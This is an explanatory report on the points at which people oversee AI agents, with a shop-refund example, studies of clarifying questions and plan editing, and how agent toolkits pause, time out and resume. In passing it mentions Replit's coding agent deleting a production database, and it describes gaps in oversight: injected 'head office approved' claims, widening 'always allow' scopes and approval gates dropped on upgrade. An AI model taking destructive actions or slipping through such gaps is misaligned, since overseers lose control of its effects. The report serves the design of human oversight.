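# When a person steps in on an AI agent's work: before the start, at a pause, after the output, or in parallel

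## The four points at which a person can step in

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps and chooses its own tools. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, search records and make payments. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive or permanent, so the people who deploy them usually keep some means of stepping in. Engineers call this having a "human in the loop", which can mean writing the agent's instructions, approving a payment, proofreading a draft, or watching the agent work, ready to stop it. These happen at different times, and the timing determines whether the person can prevent a mistake or only repair it, and how long the work is paused.

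### From text to effect

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. On its own, the model can't send an email or open a database. A second program, which engineers call the harness, reads the model's text. When that text is a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next reply. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, describes the basic cycle as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps, cost or time.

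A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to finish. A tool call is a single request by the agent to do something outside the model, and its effect is the change it makes in the world. Approval is possible because a tool call comes before its effect. For example, the text "refund $80" is only a proposal until the harness passes it to the payment system, so a person can read it while the money is still in the account.

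For example, an online kitchenware shop might use an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $80 back. The agent reads the complaint, checks the order, issues the refund and emails the customer. The first two steps change nothing. The shop might be able to recover the refund, but only with some trouble and by angering the customer, and it can't take back the email once it is sent. The refund and the email are therefore the steps worth worrying about, and a person could step in on either of them at several different times.

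### The WorkOS division

The division into four timings comes from *Why AI still needs you*, a 6 June 2025 post on the company blog of WorkOS, which sells sign-in and access software to other software companies. The post offers no experiment, data or theory from which the four types follow, but they are useful because they correspond to things engineers build.

WorkOS's first type, pre-processing, is human input that shapes the system's behaviour before it runs. The post's examples are labelling training data, setting rules, and filtering the tools an agent may use. Labelling data differs from the other two because it happens long before anyone has a task in mind and affects every agent that uses the resulting model. For someone supervising a particular agent, pre-processing means the input they give before the run starts. In the shop, a manager who doesn't yet know about the cracked kettle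 caps refunds at $100, limits them to orders from the last thirty days, and gives the agent no tool for deleting accounts.

In blocking, the agent pauses in the middle of its work and asks for a decision, a clarification or an approval. The shop's agent, for example, reads the complaint, checks the order and proposes a refund of $80. It then stops until a clerk reviews the proposal and answers, so the customer has to wait if the clerk is away.

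WorkOS defines post-processing as a review of the output before anyone finalises or delivers it. For example, the agent leaves its email as a draft, and the clerk fixes the tone and sends it. A shop might also have the clerk check yesterday's refunds each morning, after the money has gone, but WorkOS's definition doesn't cover that. People call both practices "review", and it seems sensible to let post-processing cover both, as long as readers remember that the clerk can still stop the email but can only try to reverse the refunds.

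With parallel feedback, the agent keeps working while comments, approvals and corrections arrive, and its designers have to make it cope with feedback that is late or incomplete. The clerk might be watching a dashboard, notice that the customer bought two kettles and mentioned both, and type a correction while the agent is drafting its email. The clerk might also press stop, but if the agent has already issued the refund, this only prevents the email from being sent.

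### Two questions that separate the timings

The four names describe when the person acts, but the consequences depend more directly on whether the effect and the agent are on hold until then. If the agent's work takes effect only after the person acts, the person can prevent a mistake. If the agent stops working until the person acts, every minute of human delay adds a minute to the run.

A harness can hold back a single tool call while the model continues with other work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review as an episode that pauses the relevant action, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and then resumes. The designer separately chooses whether to pause the rest of the run.

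| Timing | In the shop | Does the effect wait? | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Manager caps refunds at $100 | No, the cap applies with nobody looking | Only to start |
| Blocking | Clerk approves the refund | Yes | Yes |
| Post-processing, before release | Clerk edits the draft email | Yes | No, it has finished |
| Post-processing, after the effect | Clerk checks yesterday's refunds | No | No |
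| Parallel feedback, comment or stop | Clerk types a correction during the run | No | No |
| Parallel feedback, with a held tool call | Refund waits for the clerk while the agent drafts the email | Yes | No |

The answers don't match the labels. Post-processing and parallel feedback each get one "yes" and one "no" on the question that decides whether prevention is possible. A held refund and a draft email get the same pair of answers under different labels. Some of this confusion is in the WorkOS post, which treats parallel feedback as another name for "deferred tool execution". A deferred tool call is a gate because the refund can't happen until the clerk agrees, whereas the agent may ignore a comment.

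WorkOS's own example of post-processing has a similar problem. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, suggests lines of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. WorkOS calls this a classic case of post-processing but also describes the programmer's review as the final gate before action. If nothing happens until the programmer accepts, the effect waits just as it does in blocking. The only remaining difference is whether the agent has more work to do afterwards, and that can depend simply on where the step falls in the task. If the email is the last step of the shop's run, the same click of approval from a clerk could count as answering at a pause point or reviewing a finished output.

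The table omits a combination that exists in practice, in which the agent waits but the effect doesn't. Zhou and colleagues describe a form of review in which the agent acts first and a person inspects the result before the agent continues. The shop's agent could issue the refund, then wait for the clerk to check it before emailing the customer. This review is post-processing for the refund, since the money has already gone, but blocking for the email. Because the labels make sense only relative to a particular effect, asking whether the refund can happen before anyone has seen it is more useful than asking whether the whole run is under blocking control.

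### An older scale and the meaning of silence

Engineers were asking whether an effect should wait for a person long before there were language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. They proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. Three levels in the middle bear directly on agents:

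- At level 5 the computer carries out an action if the human approves it.
- At level 6 the computer carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.
- At level 7 the computer carries out the action and then informs the human.

In the shop example, level 5 is an ordinary approval. Level 6 is a veto window, in which the refund goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it. Level 7 is a notice that the refund has gone out. Level 6 doesn't fit neatly into the table above because the effect waits, but only for a limited time.

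These levels differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If an overworked clerk never opens the message, the customer at level 5 gets no refund and writes again, more crossly. At levels 6 and 7, the customer gets a refund that nobody has checked. A veto window therefore gives no more protection than a notice afterwards if the clerk is inattentive, although in principle it offers a chance to prevent the mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly says that when an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange amounts to "notification rather than control".

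According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted the scale to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. They did not intend it to rank designs, with lower numbers safer. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them, but Sheridan and Verplank had never set out to provide that in the original report. The three levels also don't address the second question, whether the computer does other work while the human decides. They specify only the conditions under which one action goes ahead.

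Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as independent dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. This fits agents fairly well. The shop's agent could handle nearly every complaint from start to finish while the manager keeps a cap on refunds, a hold on unusual ones, and a stop button. Removing the hold would reduce human control but hardly change how much of the work the agent does.

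### How others divide the same ground

The most common alternative to these four points is the distinction between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop. CopilotKit, a company whose software connects agents to user interfaces, says that an agent with a human in the loop waits for a decision before doing anything consequential, while an agent with a human on the loop proceeds as the human monitors it. This roughly matches the distinction between blocking and parallel feedback, but leaves out feedback before the start or after the end.

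The terms for these timings are used inconsistently. WorkOS uses "human-in-the-loop" for all four timings and "in-the-loop" for blocking alone. Red Hat, another software company, lists ten patterns on its blog, including "before the loop" for preparation and "behind the loop" for review afterwards. Its example of "on the loop" is the interrupts in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, although such an interrupt stops the run until someone answers. Red Hat uses "over the loop" for high-level direction plus a power to veto. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same phrase for control that people exercise before and after the agent's action, but not during it. A reader who meets one of these terms in a product description is better off ignoring it and checking whether the action is held until a person responds and whether the agent pauses in the meantime.

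Academic surveys tend to divide human feedback by phase. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses three: initial setup, during the task, and after it. The second phase largely combines WorkOS's blocking and parallel feedback, but WorkOS counts a person's approval of the agent's plan as blocking, while the survey counts the critique of a plan before execution as setup. The third phase covers feedback that serves future tasks. Zou and colleagues note that this feedback has no impact on the task just completed, so the phase doesn't include the clerk who edits a draft before it goes out.

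For this report, the survey's main weakness is that it merges pauses and parallel input into one middle phase. It counts both a hard stop before a payment and a remark typed while the agent keeps working as feedback "during task execution", although the stop can leave a customer waiting all afternoon and the remark doesn't delay the run. Zou and colleagues do cover waiting separately, as a choice between synchronous and delayed, asynchronous exchanges. Keeping phase and waiting apart is arguably tidier than WorkOS's scheme, which builds waiting into two of its four names.

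The review of harnesses by Zhou and colleagues lists a different set of three patterns. Approval before execution matches blocking, and review after execution is the act-then-inspect pattern described above. The third is escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops for a person. Escalation is a rule for deciding when to block rather than a separate timing. If the shop lets refunds under $50 through and stops the rest, the clerk who gets the kettle case faces the same decision as a clerk who sees every refund.

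These schemes all come from people who build or survey systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) starts instead from what developers do when they supervise software agents, and its exploratory analysis identified four forms of work. A priori control means configuring the agent and setting its boundaries, and co-planning means drafting a plan with it before execution. Real-time monitoring means observing the agent and intervening when necessary, and post-hoc review means checking and correcting its output. The first two come before the run, where WorkOS has one. None of the four corresponds exactly to blocking, in which the run stops at a pause point whether or not anybody has noticed anything. The developers' pauses fall under monitoring, because the person halts the agent after noticing something.

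The WorkOS division improves on these alternatives by naming blocking and parallel feedback separately while still covering what a person does before the agent starts and after it finishes. That makes it useful, although readers need the two questions to tell its categories apart.

### What timing leaves out

The four points don't specify who the person is. chiefmartec's *not all humans in the loop are equal*, a newsletter piece, objects that the phrase "human in the loop" treats the human as a yes-or-no value. It contrasts an intern who spends fifteen seconds ticking a box with an expert with twenty years' experience who spends forty-five minutes on a hard decision. Both could be reviewing work at the same pause point. The piece is commentary, not measurement, but the two are unlikely to catch the same errors.

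The timing also doesn't determine what the person sees. Suppose one clerk gets only the question "Refund $80?" and two buttons, while another gets the complaint, the order and the customer's photograph, which shows a kettle of a make the shop has never sold. Both runs pause before the refund, but only the second clerk has a chance of catching the fraud. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that every position a person can occupy, from setting a goal to investigating an incident, comes with different information, a different delay and a different workload. It adds that a person needs real alternatives: to inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. The first clerk has very few of these options.

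Oversight also varies in how many actions a person reviews together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people can't approve every action once agents take long chains of them. Alongside approval checkpoints and monitoring, it lists batch review and oversight with the help of AI. Batch review is partly a matter of timing, but its distinguishing feature is the number of actions a person sees at once. That number can matter a lot because some failures take shape only over many actions, a problem that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises against supervision of an agent while it acts. If forty customers send the shop the same photograph of a cracked kettle, each refund may look reasonable. A clerk who approves them one at a time, between other jobs, could easily miss the repetition. Someone who reads the week's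 refunds in a single list, with the photographs beside them, would probably notice it, but only after the shop had paid the refunds.

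## Human input before the agent starts

When an agent handles a shop's refunds, the manager can help prevent fraud by giving input before the agent starts. A check after the shop has paid can only discover the fraud. The manager can write instructions, such as "ask for a photograph of the damage", or set the agent's scope, meaning the files, accounts, tools and networks it may touch. The agent can also ask the manager questions about the task, or present a plan for the manager to correct. Instructions and answers add text to the model's input, and an edited plan replaces the steps the agent had proposed. Setting the scope changes which tool calls the harness will carry out.

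WorkOS also counts labelling training data as pre-processing, but that is part of making a model, not of supervising a run. The shop can't use labelling to tell its agent about a refund policy that changed this morning.

### Rules the model reads and limits the software enforces

Suppose the manager wants no refund above $100. If the manager writes this in the agent's instructions, the harness includes it in the model's input and the model will usually follow it, but nothing outside the model enforces the limit. The model might stop following the rule during a long run, or act on a customer's emailed claim that head office has approved $400. The harness would then pass the $400 refund to the payment system like any other. Alternatively, the harness can check the amount in every refund call and block any above $100, whatever led the model to make the call.

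Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, distinguish rules that software can enforce on coding agents from rules that depend on the model's compliance. Software can check every file access against a rule that allows reading only inside one project folder. But the rule files that users write in ordinary English for products such as Claude Code and Cursor rely on the model to follow them, which the paper calls "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That criticism seems right when an attacker plants misleading text, but too harsh for ordinary mistakes. An agent that has read the refund policy will presumably make fewer bad refunds than one that hasn't.

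Agent systems commonly let users set rules before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues examined 21 systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users configure scope and 14 let them specify policies. The count of 14 includes systems that take formal policies and systems that take plain English instructions, so it doesn't show how many enforce what the user specifies.

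Many rules are hard to turn into software checks because they depend on meaning. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project folder, which is safe or unsafe depending on how the project uses them. Most users also find it hard to write rules in a formal language, and a language model that writes the rules for them misses some. One such system, AgentSpec, produced only about 71% of the constraints it needed.

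An enforced limit also covers only what it mentions. The $100 cap doesn't stop the agent from sending the same customer three refunds of $99. A tighter scope closes more of these gaps but blocks more legitimate work. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent with no isolated environment, with OpenAI's Codex, which runs in a container without network access. Aider's setup will rarely obstruct a programmer, while Codex can't download a missing library.

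### What clarifying questions add

Instructions usually leave something out, and the agent can either guess or ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much asking helps with software repairs. They took 500 bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real reports from Python projects with tests that show whether a repair works. A language model, GPT-4o, then cut each report down to a vague summary. Agents worked in three settings:

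- In the "full" setting, the agent had the original report.
- In the "hidden" setting, it had only the summary and couldn't ask anything.
- In the "interaction" setting, it had the summary and had to question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who held the original report.

All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, but significantly fewer than when they had the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance by asking questions. Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%, partly because it asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed.

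The abstract reports improvements of "up to 74%" over the non-interactive setting. This is the relative gain for the model that improved the most. For example, an agent that solves 20 of 100 vague problems by itself and 35 by asking questions has improved by 75%. The figure can't mean 74 percentage points, because the highest success rate in the paper's breakdown of the interaction setting is about 67%, and that covers only the problems where Claude Sonnet 4 asked which files to change.

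Several features of the experiment favoured a large gain. The prompt told the agents that the user was holding back useful details and required them to ask questions, because the models mostly didn't ask otherwise. The simulated user answered at once and knew which files needed changing. The summaries were vaguer than most real vague reports, which tend to include some error messages and code. The 74% is therefore a better measure of the value of the missing information than of what a company would gain by letting its agent ask questions.

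Recognising that information is missing is a separate skill. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models could tell vague reports from complete ones, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Changing the prompt to encourage questions brought only limited improvement.

Asking more questions yielded little extra information. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they obtained nearly the same amount of new information, as measured by how far the answers shifted a numerical representation of the task. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. This spared the user unnecessary questions but didn't shorten the work. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask questions and 65 when it couldn't.

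### When an answer stops being useful

Exploring first produces better questions but also delays them, and the agent may do a lot of work on a wrong assumption in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a simple bound on what the delay costs. Let C(t) be the fraction of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, and V(t) the value of receiving the information at that time. Then

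V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If six of an agent's first ten actions depend on information it lacks, getting that information after the tenth action is worth at most 40% of what it would have been at the start. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo those six actions, which is true of sent emails but not of most file edits.

To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point in the run, whether or not the agent had noticed it was missing. They set these points as percentages of the average length of a run with complete instructions. The table shows some of their results for two of the three task collections, MCP-Atlas (which tests tool use) and SWE-Bench Pro (which tests code repair). Each number is the average probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

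| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | In the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input data, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal at the 10% point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the halfway point. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point fell on the first or second action. Users should therefore say what they want before the agent does anything. Supplying missing input data, such as which file to read, helped less, but the benefit faded more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of the data themselves.

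The paper's results contradict its abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Input data that arrived at the 90% point did seem to hurt performance on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, input data and constraints were still better than never asking at every point tested. One plausible reason is that an agent can rewrite code. Another is that some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were so short that all five points fell on the first action. The samples were also small, with only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model for each row of the table.

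Gulati and colleagues then recorded when three models chose to ask questions, over 300 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label is strange, because every task had something missing and the model asked nothing in nearly half of its sessions, even if some of the gaps were harmless. Its questions about goals do seem to have come too late, though.

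### Reading and editing the plan

A plan lets the manager notice a misunderstanding that the agent hasn't detected, though people may not use that opportunity. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 crowd workers supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six initial plans were good and three had faults.

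Editing clearly improved one of the faulty plans. The task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both trades into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it missed a trade every time when nobody could edit the plan. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but only 10% to 13% of participants who could edit the plan ended up with the right result.

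Editing the three good plans lowered their average quality from 5.0 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. A plan that already scores 5 can't improve, so editing looked worse in this study than it would have if most of the plans had been faulty. Across all six tasks, the agent got the right result 54% of the time with no human involvement, 47% when people could edit only the plan, and 56% when they could edit the plan and correct the actions. In the study, plan editing had no significant overall effect on these results.

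They had also expected that working on the plan would make people better at judging it. But whether or not participants could edit, their trust was calibrated only about half the time, meaning that they trusted a good plan or distrusted a faulty one. On the three faulty plans, no group was distrustful more than 27% of the time. The plans were orderly and covered most of the request, which seems to have been enough for many people to trust them. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Those who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

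It's unclear how far this applies to the shop. The participants had no stake in the tasks beyond a small bonus, and they had to understand an artificial rule about one action per step. A manager who knows the refund policy might spot a wrong refund more easily. But newer models may write plans whose faults are harder to see.

Some of the difficulty might come from how agents present their plans. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that takes a plan from a programmer's terminal and displays it in a browser as cards, one per step. The user can edit, reorder or delete the cards and attach constraints to them before execution. In the demonstration, Claude Code planned the training of a small image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked only which software framework to use, without showing what would follow. The cards showed the whole sequence, and the user added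 requests to save the model every ten rounds of training and to keep the graphics processor more than 90% busy.

This is a sensible design, but Zhuang and colleagues offer demonstrations rather than a controlled user study, so we don't yet know whether the cards help people find faults. The user's additions are also still only requests, so writing "more than 90%" on a card doesn't make the harness stop a run that uses 60%.

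### Whether approving a plan is prior input or a pause

WorkOS classifies plan approval as blocking, while Zou and colleagues classify it as setup. Plan approval happens before the agent has changed anything, but that doesn't settle the question, because every blocking pause comes before the change it controls.

WorkOS is right that approving a plan is blocking, because both the agent and the effects of its work wait for a person. By the time the shop's manager reads the plan, the run has begun: the agent has received the complaint and perhaps looked up the order. It does nothing more until the manager replies, so the refund and the email wait too.

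Suppose a person approves a plan that includes the step "refund the customer if the order is valid". When the agent later decides that the order is valid, it sends $80 without waiting for anyone. For that refund, the approved plan is prior input, and it constrains the model no more than any other written instruction. A stricter harness could record the exact refund at approval and refuse anything else, so that approving the plan would amount to approving the refund. A company that buys an agent whose users "approve the plan" should therefore find out whether the software compares later tool calls with the plan.

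Clarifying questions also fall between input before the start and input at a pause. An agent that stops to ask which kettle the customer means has paused, but the answer is prior input for the rest of the work. If the shop's complaint form had asked for the order number, the agent would not have had to stop.

### What nobody can specify in advance

Wang and colleagues argue that input before the start can't be enough on its own. An agent's surroundings change during a run, so new subtasks appear and the agent has to revise its plan. This means a user can't list in advance every permission the agent will need. Many decisions also depend on facts about the user's situation that appear in neither the instruction nor the rules. For example, the shop's manager might write a careful policy on cracked kettles and then receive a complaint from a customer whose kettle cracked and burned her hand.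 A possible legal claim now matters more than the $80, and the policy doesn't cover it.

Experimental evidence supports the claim that some gaps appear only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which an attentive reader can often find in the description.

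These numbers don't show how often such gaps occur in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that the gaps would emerge gradually. A user who knew the database well might also have noticed more of these gaps in advance than the model did. But users can't know that a definition is missing until they look at the data, and those who delegate a task often haven't looked.

The study by He and colleagues shows a related limit of plan review. In a travel-planning task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, while letting them edit only the plan made no difference. Across the study, about a third of the runs that started from a high-quality plan still produced a wrong result.

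The usual reply, that good questions at the start prevent interruptions later, is plausible but untested. If the agent learns on its first action that the manager puts keeping the customer above almost everything else, it can make a dozen later choices without asking. The results on goals from Gulati and colleagues fit this. They also found that in the simulated office tasks, the share of early work that turned out to be unnecessary rose from zero when the information arrived at the 10% point to about 22% when it arrived at the 90% point. But they measured success and wasted work and didn't count interruptions.

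The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different information. Users generally know their goals at the start, so the agent should ask about those then. Questions about the data often have to wait until the agent has seen it. Asking everything at the start would also burden the user with questions the agent could have answered itself.

Letting an agent ask questions isn't enough to make it ask good ones. In the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time when it had all the information and 39% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. Training may help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, it got better at both asking and completing the tasks, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) designs training objectives around the kinds of information that most affect success in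 software tasks.

Human input before the start can be enough to prevent a particular harm. If the shop's agent has no tool that can delete accounts, and no indirect way to do it, it won't delete one, however strange the complaint. Scope limits like this can rule out specific effects without anyone foreseeing the circumstances, but they can't ensure that the agent chooses correctly among the actions it can still take.

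### How scope widens

Scope also tends to change after the manager has set it. When an agent asks permission for something outside its scope, the product may offer "always allow" as well as a one-time yes. Suppose the agent asks whether it may refund a customer to a new card because the old one has expired. The clerk confirms that the card has expired and clicks "always allow" to avoid being asked again. Two days later, someone who has broken into another customer's account requests a refund to a new card, and the agent sends it without asking the clerk.

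The clerk's decision on Wednesday was reasonable for that customer, but the harness stored it as a rule about all customers. The clerk clicked at a pause point, and the click then became prior input for every later run. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks, along with permissions that last a whole session, only widen the scope, because products have no principled way to narrow it. They argue this from how the products work and don't measure how fast scopes grow. They also cite the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025, but they trace it to a configuration that was too broad, which is different from gradual widening.

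Written preferences can also build up over time. AgentClick saves a user's corrections to a memory file that the agent reads in later runs. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in an email, and the agent wrote its next reply in the same style without being told. This saves effort, but the saved style might not suit every email, such as a reply to a customer with a burned hand.

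More specific permissions would help. The clerk could allow refunds to a new card only for this customer, only below $50, or only until the end of the day. Wang and colleagues found no production system with a principled way to both widen and narrow scope as the work changes. Narrow permissions also bring back some of the questions that "always allow" was meant to remove, and a clerk who answers them every morning may stop reading them.

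## How a blocking pause works

When an agent asks a clerk whether it may refund a customer to a new card, the harness has already stopped the run. It holds back the refund, saves the run's state, and waits for an answer, which may take a minute or a week. Toolkits for building agents now include most of the features needed for this, but they differ in what happens when nobody answers or two answers arrive at once.

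### From the tool call to the answer

The sequence in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), is typical. For the cracked kettle it would go like this:

1. The model requests a refund of $80. Before carrying out the request, the SDK checks the approval rule for the refund tool.
2. If the rule requires approval and nobody has decided yet, the SDK doesn't make the refund. It adds the request to a list of pending approvals and pauses the run at the end of the model's turn.
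3. The shop's own program turns the state of the run into text and stores it, perhaps in a database. The server can then shut down.
4. The program shows the clerk the name of the tool and its arguments, and the clerk approves or rejects the request.
5. The program loads the saved state, adds the decision and resumes the run. After a yes, the SDK makes the refund. After a no, it sends the model a short text about the rejection, which the clerk can write.

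In outline, the shop's code might look like this:

```
when the model requests refund(order, amount):
    if amount < 50:
        return pay(order, amount)
    id = save(run, order, amount)
    ask(clerk, id)
    stop

when the clerk answers request id:
    run, order, amount = load(id)
    if answer is "approve":  result = pay(order, amount)
    if answer is "edit":     result = pay(order, answer.amount)
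    if answer is "reject":   result = "Refused: " + answer.reason
    resume(run, result)
```

The "edit" line adds an option beyond OpenAI's approve and reject. In LangChain's LangGraph, the person's answer can be any simple data, so a clerk can correct the amount or reply to an open question such as "which kettle?". An edit needs the same checks as the original request. If the harness applies the $100 cap only to the model's request, $800 will be sent if a clerk types that amount by mistake.

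A rejection stops only that tool call. The run continues, and the model may propose a smaller refund or try a different tool.

### Which actions trigger a pause

Developers usually attach the pause rule to particular tools, because if the harness paused before every tool call, the clerk would have to approve each order look-up, even though a look-up changes nothing. In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or write a function that decides from the arguments. OpenAI's sample function requires approval for an email if the subject contains "spam". The shop's function would compare the amount with $50.

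A fixed list of tools is easy to audit, but it treats a $3 refund the same as a $300 one. A threshold saves the clerk's time but has the same gap as the $100 cap, since several small refunds can each stay below it and together exceed it. The developer could have the function add up earlier refunds, as long as the program records them.

An agent can also pause when it is unsure, if the harness gives the model a way to ask for help. This suits unclear instructions, where a rule about amounts would not help. It is a poor safeguard for payments because an agent that has misread an order number does not doubt its reading. The experiments on clarifying questions also found that most models are bad at noticing missing information.

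The rule can also come from outside the team that builds the agent. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* distinguishes approvals that the agent's developer adds from questions that come from an outside tool. For example, a payment service might ask the user to confirm a purchase on its own web page, even if the shop's developer didn't plan a pause there.

### How long the run waits

LangGraph waits indefinitely by default. Cloudflare, which rents out computing services, lets a run wait for months or years, though its sample expense program stops waiting after seven days. Another Cloudflare example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24.

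If nobody responds before a pause times out, the harness can refuse, proceed or escalate. Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling automated jobs, lets the developer decide which. The sample approval in Airflow's *HITLOperator (Human-in-the-loop)* treats five minutes without a response as "Reject". Agno, another toolkit, cancels the whole workflow by default, but a developer can set it to skip or approve the step instead. Two of the samples in Agno's *HumanReview Config*, one for a draft email and one for a software deployment, are set to approve after five minutes, so the work goes ahead unless someone rejects it in that time.

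Refusal is the sensible default for a refund because the shop keeps the money and the clerk can still send it later. But if the agent is waiting for approval to suspend an account that a thief is using, refusing after an hour without a reply lets the thief keep using it. In that case, it might be better to proceed, since the shop can restore the account afterwards.

Waiting can also tie up computing resources, which is why Airflow changed its design. In versions 3.1 and 3.2, a task waiting for an ordinary approval gave up its slot among the worker processes that run tasks, but it still occupied a component called the triggerer. According to kaxil, the developer who proposed the change, one unanswered question kept the triggerer running for the whole wait, whether minutes or days.

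Before version 3.3, reviews of an agent's output used more resources. According to Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, each review kept its worker slot until it ended and checked for an answer every ten seconds by default. If a company had eight slots and eight unread reviews on a Friday evening, no other task could use a worker until someone answered a review on Monday. Since version 3.3, both kinds of task wait in a state called "awaiting_input", which takes up neither a worker slot nor the triggerer.

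The software may also change during a long wait. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run and keeping the old SDK installed beside the new one. Agno moved its approval settings within its configuration format, and when the current version loads an old saved workflow, it drops the old settings with a warning. It doesn't restore the approval gates, so a workflow that used to stop before each refund could then issue refunds without approval.

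### Steps that happen twice

Because a waiting run no longer occupies a process, a new process must return to the pause point when the run resumes. LangGraph does this by rerunning the node, the block of code that contains the pause, from its first line. Airflow likewise reruns the task. Apache Airflow's *Human in the Loop (HITL) Operators* describes a task that issues a refund and then asks a clerk whether to email the customer. When the clerk answers, the task starts again and issues a second refund.

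Airflow's remedy is to save the refund's number in storage that outlasts the pause and to skip the refund if a number is already there. A small gap remains because the next attempt will pay again if the process stops after issuing the refund but before saving its number.

LangChain recommends putting side effects after the pause or in a separate node. A developer in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* complained that splitting nodes "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes code that calls several tools. After a pause, Code Mode reruns that code but takes the results of completed calls from a log.

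Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five toolkits resume a run, counting effects in a record outside the toolkit. CrewAI had documented that its checkpoints let a run resume without repeating completed work. In Khan's test, one step finished, the next crashed, and the restored run repeated the finished step. CrewAI's own counter ended on the correct number, so only the outside record showed the duplicate. If the step had been a card payment, the second charge would have appeared on the shop's bank statement but not in the agent's logs.

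A different kind of duplicate occurs when one request is answered twice. If the clerk double-clicks "approve" and the shop's website passes each click to a different process, both processes in the pseudocode load the request and pay. Khan found that LangGraph ignores a second approval that arrives after the first has finished, but not one that arrives while the first is still in progress. When 16 processes answered one request at the same moment, the approved step ran 16 times in each of the ten repetitions, on both databases Khan tried.

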